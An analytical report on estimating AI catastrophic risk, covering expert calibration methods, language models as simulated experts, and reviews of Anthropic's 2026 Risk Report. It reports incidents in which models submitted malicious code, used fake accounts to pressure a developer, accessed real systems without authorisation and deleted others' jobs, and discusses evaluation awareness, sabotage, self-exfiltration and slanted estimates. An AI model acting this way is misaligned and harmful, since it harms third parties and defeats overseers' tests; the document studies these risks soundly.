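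These ratios are no guide to correcting very low estimates. The Shuttle's failure rate was 1.5 times one estimate and 1,500 times another only because the second estimate was so much lower. An AI analyst who calculates a risk of one in a million and multiplies it by five has assumed that the missing risk is only four in a million, which none of these cases supports. As with the chance that an argument is unsound, the outside-model probability needs its own estimate, which doesn't shrink because the calculated figure is small.

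Rockets also became safer under conditions that AI may not meet. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of a new launcher typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers could see each failure, find its cause and fix it before flying much the same vehicle again. An AI system that deceives its testers may fail without anyone noticing. A developer may also replace a model with a more capable one before learning much from the first.

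Forecasts about AI are beginning to have a track record too. Most participants in the epidemic survey were wrong by at least five years about when AI would match expert virologists. Developers could collect much more such evidence by publishing their lists of threats in advance and recording how many real incidents were on them. Most of those incidents would be minor, so the record would still be weak evidence of the chance of a catastrophe, but it would show how often developers miss a threat.

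## What structured expert judgement can and cannot supply

Where there is no track record, AI risk analysts have to ask experts for estimates. Structured expert judgement is a fixed procedure for asking the questions, limiting how much the experts discuss them, and combining the answers. Some versions also test the experts. A good procedure makes the answers more reliable, but it gives no information about dangers the questions leave out.

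### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the classical model in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it for volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. Its distinctive feature is a set of calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

An expert answers each question by giving three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the bins should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

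The formulas are in Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. Let pᵢ be the share of true values that should fall in bin i, sᵢ the share that did, and N the number of questions. The mismatch between the two is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over the four bins and ln is the natural logarithm. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that the expert's stated probabilities are probably wrong.

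An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. If rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that bin i takes up, the information score for one question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

An expert's information score is higher when the expert puts most of the probability in a small part of the range. The analyst averages this score over all the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The panel's combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst scores this answer as if it came from one more expert and picks the cut-off that gives it the best score.

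In this invented example, two experts answer ten questions. For simplicity, the plausible range is always 0 to 100 and each expert gives the same three values every time.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 |
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.08 |
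| Weight | 70% | 30% |

Expert B's ranges should have missed one of the ten true values but missed four. B's answers are 3.5 times as informative as A's, but A's calibration score is eight times as high, so A gets more weight. If B had missed two more, B's calibration score would have been 0.002 and B's weight less than 1%, so two questions can decide whether an expert has much influence.

### Discussion and revision

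SaferAI used a different procedure, the IDEA protocol, for its estimates of ransomware attacks. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first investigate the question and answer it privately, with a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range. Then they discuss their answers with a facilitator, mainly to share evidence and find out whether they understood the question the same way. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst aggregates the second estimates.

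In the Sheffield method, experts discuss their individual judgements until they agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares this method with Cooke's classical method. A single distribution is convenient, but it can hide a disagreement that a decision-maker would want to know about.

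In SaferAI's study, superforecasters led the discussion and every expert had equal weight. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some experts' stated confidence was almost unrelated to how unusual their answers were. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value for attacks with AI that was only a third of the value for attacks without it, and equal weighting gave that answer as much influence as a careful one.

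### Tests of performance weighting

Experts often do badly on calibration questions, usually because they are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

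The benefit of giving better experts more weight is hard to prove. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights had the higher combined score in all but one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that earlier comparisons of this kind weren't convincing because Cooke and a colleague had used the same questions to set and test the weights, and had judged the results with the formula that produced the weights.

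To deal with the first problem, Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of each set of questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by luck about once in 1,000 times.

It scored higher than equal weighting because its ranges were narrower, even though they were less well calibrated. Its information score was about twice as high and its calibration score about three-quarters as high, so the product of the two was about 1.5 times as high. That is a good trade for someone planning next year's budget, but it is less attractive for someone worried about a rare catastrophe, who has more to fear from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide.

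Eggstaff and colleagues ran the largest test, using every possible split of the questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting again did significantly better than equal weighting. Its middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. This result is especially useful because Cooke's scoring formula does not include distance from the truth.

Other researchers found that performance weighting had a smaller advantage or none. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

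Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weight and their average is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted average gives tails only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes one of the heads instead, heads gets only a 32% chance, so the method predicts every removed toss poorly. This bias makes the negative results less persuasive.

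Critics also object that Cooke's calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that experts can maximise only by stating what they believe. Cooke replies that the full weight, with its cut-off, does reward honesty in the long run, but a study with ten questions may be too short for that to help.

The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions all depend on the price of oil and the price changes unexpectedly, a good expert will miss many of them at once and look incompetent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with dependent questions in which a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them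 can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

Calibration questions about AI would probably have this problem, since the pace of AI progress affects almost all of them. The tests still support using performance weights when an analyst has enough varied questions, and equal weights otherwise. But a weighted average always lies between the panel's lowest and highest answers, so if every expert has left out the same danger, changing the weights cannot correct the omission.

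### The limits of the question

A well-calibrated panel can answer a question correctly and still give a misleading impression of the total risk. Suppose experts correctly estimate how often ransomware groups will get into small firms through flawed software, but criminals meanwhile find it cheaper to bribe employees. The panel made no mistake, because nobody asked it about bribery. Its estimate was conditional on the analyst's threat model.

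Some threats are also hard to express in the form a model requires. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase due to AI still gives zero. They say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Similarly, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, since each covers a fraction of the possible scenarios.

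Every procedure described here allows an analyst to add a question about harm "by any other route", and doing so is worthwhile. But the answer deserves less trust than the others, because people give too little probability to causes that a list leaves out, and calibration questions that test for this error are difficult to write.

Calibration questions from a familiar field may also reveal little about how well an expert can predict unprecedented events. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* distinguishes domain questions, which come from the same field as the real ones, from less closely related "adjacent" questions. It also favours questions about the future over questions about the past. For an AI-enabled epidemic, an analyst could ask about next year's flu season or next year's AI test scores. An expert who did well on both would have shown sound knowledge of two relevant subjects,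 but not an ability to predict what a terrorist would do with an AI system that doesn't yet exist.

The 33 studies don't test whether experts who do well on calibration questions also do well on the quantities analysts want to know. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that those quantities are rarely observed, so they use performance on some calibration questions to predict performance on others. Their results are evidence that skill carries over between similar questions, but the quantities of interest in AI risk are much less similar to anything with a known answer.

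Calibration questions are also a poor test of how well experts estimate small probabilities. Asking for 90% ranges on ten questions can reveal an expert whose ranges miss the true value half the time, but not one who puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. By the rule of three, an expert would need to have rated about 3,000 independent events at most 1 in 1,000, with none of them happening, to support those estimates with 95% confidence. No AI risk expert has a record like that. A good calibration score is therefore only weak evidence for an expert's AI risk numbers, though a bad score is still a good reason to distrust them.

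### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included some calibration questions about AI. Participants forecast AI's scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. They also forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

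When the Forecasting Research Institute checked these forecasts in 2025, it found that AI had progressed faster than most participants expected on all four questions. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

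Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than four independent misses, for the reason Calleo gives. Someone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong. But the pace of AI affects nearly every AI risk estimate, so even a single error about it is serious and a good reason not to rely on the tournament's extinction figures.

The largest disagreements about AI catastrophe concern whether a misaligned system would do enormous damage and whether people would stop it. A mathematics score doesn't test either, so the forecasting record doesn't show that the people who gave the highest risk estimates were right. The record also doesn't show that analysts should always prefer specialists. Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but superforecasters did better than biosecurity specialists at predicting how much AI would help novices in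 a laboratory.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's performance on tests and then expected too much from it in that laboratory trial. A risk estimate requires both judgements, and the errors may not cancel out.

### Asking for the parts or the total

SaferAI asks experts about each step of an attack and calculates the total itself. In 2026, a commenter named Fabien challenged this approach in an online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models. He was apparently Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic and had co-written an earlier paper with SaferAI staff. He thought analysts would get better estimates by fully describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year.

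SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about and reached consensus on them more easily. It also cited three studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996, which the textbook *Uncertain Judgements* treats as evidence that estimating the parts of a quantity gives better results than estimating the whole directly. SaferAI admitted that these studies are old and might not apply to its kind of model. It also wasn't sure whether better answers to the narrow questions made up for the errors from combining them.

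Fabien thought expert agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The analyst then settles that disagreement alone by choosing the model's structure, and the final estimate no longer shows that the experts disagreed.

SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about the total may just be imagining different scenarios, whereas a narrow question gives them the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is real. This is a fair point, but it also supports Fabien's argument. If experts imagine different scenarios when free to choose, nobody knows which scenario is right, and fixing one removes that uncertainty from the estimate without resolving it. SaferAI conceded that letting experts use their own interpretations might average over many assumptions, and said it hadn't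 tested this.

Fabien also objected that the model assumes that success doesn't attract more attackers and that defenders do nothing new. He added that attackers might run out of easy targets, and that governments might step in if the damage grew large enough. Each of these effects could greatly change the total, and an expert who estimates the total directly can allow for all of them at once. SaferAI agreed that its models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, but doubted that experts could keep so many effects in mind.

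Adding links between factors to the model would require much more work from experts. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of possible links between pairs of factors grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors have ten possible links, while the ten factors in the ransomware model have 45. Including them all could mean asking experts for up to 45 more numbers, most of which they would have to guess.

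The strongest argument for asking experts about each step separately is that other people can check the result. A reader who doubts the ransomware estimate can find the step that seems wrong, change it and recalculate, and a defender can see which step to block. Neither is possible with a single figure for total damage. Fabien agreed that experts should explain their forecasts, with explicit models where these help, but he wanted the detailed estimates to inform a final judgement instead of determining it through a formula.

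Estimates of the parts are better for choosing between safeguards, because an error in the overall level of risk often affects every option alike. For the total, Fabien's case for a direct estimate is stronger, because a formula can't include an effect that its designer left out. A weakness of his method is that nobody can tell what a direct answer includes.

Asking both questions would be better still, because the gap between the answers is informative. The superforecasters who considered Carlsmith's six premises gave probabilities that multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. In Bates's survey, the product was 18.7% and the direct estimate was 23.2%. Part of the gap may be inconsistency, and part may be the probability that people give to routes outside the premises. An analyst could ask the experts what they had in mind and so find scenarios to add to the model. SaferAI said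 it would like to use both methods and compare them, but lacked the time and money to pay enough experts.

### Language models as simulated experts

The one SaferAI scenario that used human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team simulated the experts for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts gave much lower figures than the humans for quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps because all five shared one AI model. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI than from a less capable one, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the other can. The humans became less certain as they considered more advanced AI, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern, so a simulated panel could seem most reassuring where human experts are least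 certain.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly, though Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so this isn't a fully independent check. They first gave simulated panels the scores of various AI systems on a set of hacking or bug-finding tasks and asked them to predict one more system's score, which was already known. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

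The simulated experts' result is impressive, but filling a gap in a table of scores is easier than estimating a new risk. On one of the three benchmarks, their largest error was for a system better than any they had seen. A developer about to release its most capable model yet is in the same position. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so using them did not eliminate overconfidence.

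Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated experts to repeat three earlier studies. In one of those studies, two panels of human cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with an AI's help. The two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. When human panels disagree this much, a model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate. Choosing different human experts could also have changed the original result more than replacing them with an AI model did.

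According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give an average of $550,000. The question was about the average among victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

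This misreading makes an answer 70% too low. That is also the largest gap Murray and colleagues reported between human and simulated experts on any quantity, so some of their gap may have the same cause. If so, an ambiguous question produced part of what looked like excessive caution in the AI model. Human experts can misread questions too, but few analysts can bring them back and ask again.

The best reason to use simulated experts is that an analyst can easily change one condition, rerun the panel and see how far the estimate moves. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, for example, adding newer observations to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's middle estimates of sea-level rise by 11–28%.

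Adding more simulated experts does little to make the estimate more reliable. In the ransomware study, estimates from different invented specialists played by the same AI model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, but by only 0.5 points after they had seen a summary of one another's views. When different AI models played the same specialist, their estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. An analyst can therefore get a more realistic idea of the uncertainty by using several AI models and comparing their first answers, before the summary makes them more alike.

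Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper concern that the tool producing the estimate is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. Both may have learned the same mistaken beliefs about what AI can do. A more capable system might also recognise that its answers will affect a decision about AI, and slant them accordingly. A developer that used its own model to estimate that model's risk would be relying on the model's honesty both in the tests of its behaviour and in the estimate based on them.

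## How AI developers and their reviewers treat risk outside their threat models

In August 2026, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft assessment of the risk from Anthropic's models omitted or misrepresented anything the company knew. The model's review acknowledged the conflict of interest and called the draft largely faithful, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It also said one section was more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic published the criticisms and agreed they were fair.

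The assessment is part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document about the models the company had by 15 July 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has required such reports since February. The policy covers four threats: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The chapter on misalignment is unusual because it gives risk from outside the threat model a separate term in the calculation.

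### Eight pathways and everything else

In that chapter, Anthropic considers an AI model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. The risk is the total catastrophic harm to expect from such behaviour, after subtracting the harm that safeguards prevent. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

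total risk = natural misalignment by a listed pathway + natural misalignment by an unlisted pathway + deliberately engineered misalignment

The list has eight pathways. A model might do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It might help misaligned successors by hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting their training data. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Misalignment is "engineered" if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose.

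Anthropic then divides the risk from the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, so that it affects the model's behaviour in many situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in particular ones. For each type, the expected harm is

probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

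The table shows the ratings that Anthropic's claims imply.

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because examples have occurred | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated jointly with harm | Low, rated jointly with probability | Low |

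This division covers every case, because all misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not. But it doesn't provide the values to put into the formulas. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, accepts the formulas as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure their inputs.

Most of the ratings also depend on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the checks people use to evaluate and control them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

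An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that if the model has no covert capabilities, there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and 40% of the resulting harm would not be prevented. If it does have them, the figures are 20% and 95%. With a 10% chance of covert capabilities, the two figures average 2.9% and 45.5%, and multiplying those averages gives 1.3%. But the high values occur together, so the correct figure is 0.9 × 1% × 40% + 0.1 × 20% × 95%, or about 2.3%. That is nearly six times the 0.4% that someone would get by assuming the model has no covert capabilities.

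### Whether the list is long enough

Anthropic addresses the unlisted pathways by claiming that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It essentially argues that it looked carefully for ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found these eight, and has good reasons to think that each is unlikely or manageable.

Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects the claim. He compares the eight pathways to test data in machine learning, which researchers keep out of training because a model can score well on examples it has already seen just by memorising them. If Anthropic had chosen its safeguards without considering these eight threats, and the safeguards had worked against all of them, that would be good evidence that they would also work against a ninth. But Anthropic prepared for the eight specifically, so its success against them is weak evidence about threats it did not expect.

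Anthropic's best reply is that much of its argument doesn't depend on the list of routes to harm. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that general evidence about a model's abilities and behaviour is strongly reassuring about any route that requires the model to work for a long time, very reliably and without being detected. A model that can't do such work can't follow any route that requires it, listed or not. Anthropic conceded that general evidence was less reassuring about other routes, so it also analysed the most obvious ones individually.

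This reply works better for unlisted plots than for unlisted accidents, because accidents may not require reliability or secrecy. Mowshowitz points out that the threat model covers only intentional harm. He thinks most of the harm was a side effect of what the AI systems were trying to do in the 2026 failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's report describes a smaller accident at Anthropic, in which an AI agent with access to sensitive computing resources deleted many other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake.

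Anthropic has sometimes been more explicit about the limits of its claims. In April 2026 it published its *Alignment Risk Update* for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it revised two sections that had appeared to describe the total risk. It clarified that the estimate was conditional and covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks.

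### Completeness claims in safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries often set out this kind of reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model can't significantly help anyone carry out a cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly, perhaps one for each kind of attack. The smaller claims prove the main one only if they cover every kind of attack that matters. This assumption is a completeness claim, and it needs its own evidence, because testing the listed attacks can't show that the list is complete.

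Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, worked through a safety case about cyberattacks using a method called Assurance 2.0. Under this method, authors have to justify how they divide each claim and look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put a number on their confidence in the main claim, although trying to do so could improve the argument.

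Completeness deserves attention because doubt about it can limit confidence in the whole argument, however well each pathway is studied. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that each of eight pathways is safe, treats the eight as independent, and is 80% confident that the list is complete. Its confidence in the whole argument is 0.99⁸ × 0.8, or about 74%. Raising its confidence in every pathway to 99.9% increases the total only to about 79%. To exceed 80%, the developer needs either better evidence that the list is complete or evidence that any missing pathways are also safe.

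A developer can guarantee completeness by dividing a claim into logically exhaustive categories, as Anthropic does with known and unknown misalignment. But one category then contains whatever nobody has identified, which is as hard to estimate as the catch-all hypothesis in philosophy. With a list of concrete threats, people can investigate every item but can't be sure that the list is complete. Anthropic uses both methods, so most of the doubt about completeness concerns its claim that eight pathways are enough.

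Two teams could test that claim by listing threats independently. If one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, then the second team has found half of the first team's threats. If the second team was equally likely to find any threat, its 15 are about half of all threats, which makes the total about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. For AI threats, the estimate would probably be too low, because people who work on AI safety read the same papers and are likely to overlook the same things. Even so, a small overlap would be a clear sign that the lists are incomplete.

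### Eleven months without classifiers

A risk estimate can be misleading even if its list of threats is complete, because a safeguard may not be working. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automated filters, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to AI models and rate their answers to help train them.

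About 50,000 people had this access, and their exchanges with the models numbered around 133 million. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. In a separate security failure in 2026, other contractors used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could have accessed Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

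After discovering the longer gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public.

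That conclusion is probably right, but the search can't rule out rare attackers. By the rule of three, finding no misuse among 50,000 people is good evidence that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 such people would misuse this access. The rate could still be higher than one in a million, and one person may be enough to cause an epidemic. The calculation also assumes that Sonnet 5 would have flagged every serious case.

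The discovery also led Anthropic to revise its February 2026 rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low", but now says the risk at the time was "low", because it hadn't considered the feedback platforms in its February report. A gap in safeguards makes misuse more likely even if nobody exploits it, so Anthropic could consistently raise the rating while believing that nobody had used this one. It had learned nothing new about attackers or about what its models could do. The February rating depended on the unstated and false assumption that the classifiers covered all the traffic that mattered.

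Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about, and its record supports this. The August report describes how a model's private reasoning had accidentally influenced its training. Anthropic had believed it had fixed almost all the causes of this problem, and then found more. Mowshowitz thought the rate of such mistakes was no worse than he would have expected, and credited Anthropic for publishing them. But the chance that a safeguard isn't working is clearly too high for a developer to leave out of its calculation.

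### The UK test and the misalignment rating

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with the model's cyber safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately provided. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer to approve it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute said no harm resulted.

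It made the incident public on 4 August. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company's test environment connected them to the internet by mistake. In its Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The UK incident was therefore one of several reasons for the change, and Anthropic had not yet examined the records of that test.

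Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" to allow for greater uncertainty, effectively adding a margin for the possibility that its reasoning was wrong. According to Claude's review of the draft, senior people in the company disagreed about whether to add this margin.

Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty alone justifies at least "low", and is inclined to choose "medium". He also notes that the original rating of "very low" for the total could not have been right, because Anthropic rates one of its three parts, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low".

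Anthropic didn't choose the incidents, so they also provide a rough test of the eight pathways. None of the pathways clearly describes a model that attacks strangers' computers to complete an assigned task. The first widely publicised examples of seriously harmful behaviour by Claude models mostly fell outside the list, which should lower confidence that it is complete. But the incidents were far from catastrophic, so they don't refute the claim that the list covers the main routes to catastrophe.

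Although cyber incidents helped to raise the misalignment rating, the Risk Report has no chapter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that such attacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but he finds the omission odd. Anthropic (2026) describes criminals' use of its models in a separate threat intelligence report, with cases from December 2025 to August 2026. That report describes how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of attacks, but documented cases are not an estimate of the total risk. Combining every rating in the Risk Report would still leave out AI-enabled cyberattacks, the subject of SaferAI's nine cyber models.

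Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard it is to know when a list of them is complete. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 test records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic later discovered this search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

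Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but doesn't prove the wider search was thorough. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so finding them again is weaker evidence of thoroughness.

### What a test result assumes

Developers who use test results to predict how an AI model will behave elsewhere have to assume that the model doesn't behave differently in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, makes this assumption doubtful. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Its August report lists four main limitations, one of which is more evaluation awareness than expected.

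The problem is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The model may not have believed it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave as it would otherwise. But with a figure this high, a developer can take very few results at face value.

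Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the rate of such behaviour is below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 40 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper limit on the rate of harmful behaviour in those conditions is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times as high.

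After the UK incident, the institute repeated the test with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the drop in attacks. Both could have contributed, and comparing attack rates can't separate their effects.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it's being tested. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it may have thought its targets weren't real. This doesn't fully explain the UK case, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Perhaps it didn't believe the message or put finishing the task first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)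 attributes the incidents partly to security failures and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Mowshowitz adds that evaluation awareness matters most in dangerous models, the ones developers most want to detect, because only a dangerous model has reason to act differently when it notices a test. A developer that measures how much awareness affects its current models may therefore underestimate how much it would affect a dangerous one.

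### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since October 2025. It has usually found Anthropic's conclusions easier to accept than the arguments for them, and its method lets it judge the two separately. For the February 2026 report, METR asked three questions about each major claim: whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim based on any evidence.

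If the reasoning is inadequate, the third judgement has to rest on other evidence. For the 2025 pilot report, METR saw an unredacted version and a critical review by another team at Anthropic, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. Both METR and the Anthropic review team endorsed the overall rating but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged when they published the pilot.

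In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted that the risk was low, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of the model's behaviour and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. METR also used its own measurements of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from several of its unpublished tests. This evidence is valuable because a mistake in Anthropic's tests wouldn't affect it, but both sets of tests could fail in the same way if the model recognised that it was being tested.

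METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It objected that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate the work and had given too little attention to the possibility that AI would greatly speed up progress before then. This was an objection to the threat model, so better evidence about full automation wouldn't have resolved it.

The sharpest criticism came in October 2026 from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to its models' limited capabilities, and much less to its safeguards or alignment training. But they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a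 higher risk if there were one.

This agreement supports Anthropic's rating less than it might seem to. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating has to rise as they become more capable, unless the safeguards or the evidence about alignment also improve. And a method that would give the same answer whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence about which it is.

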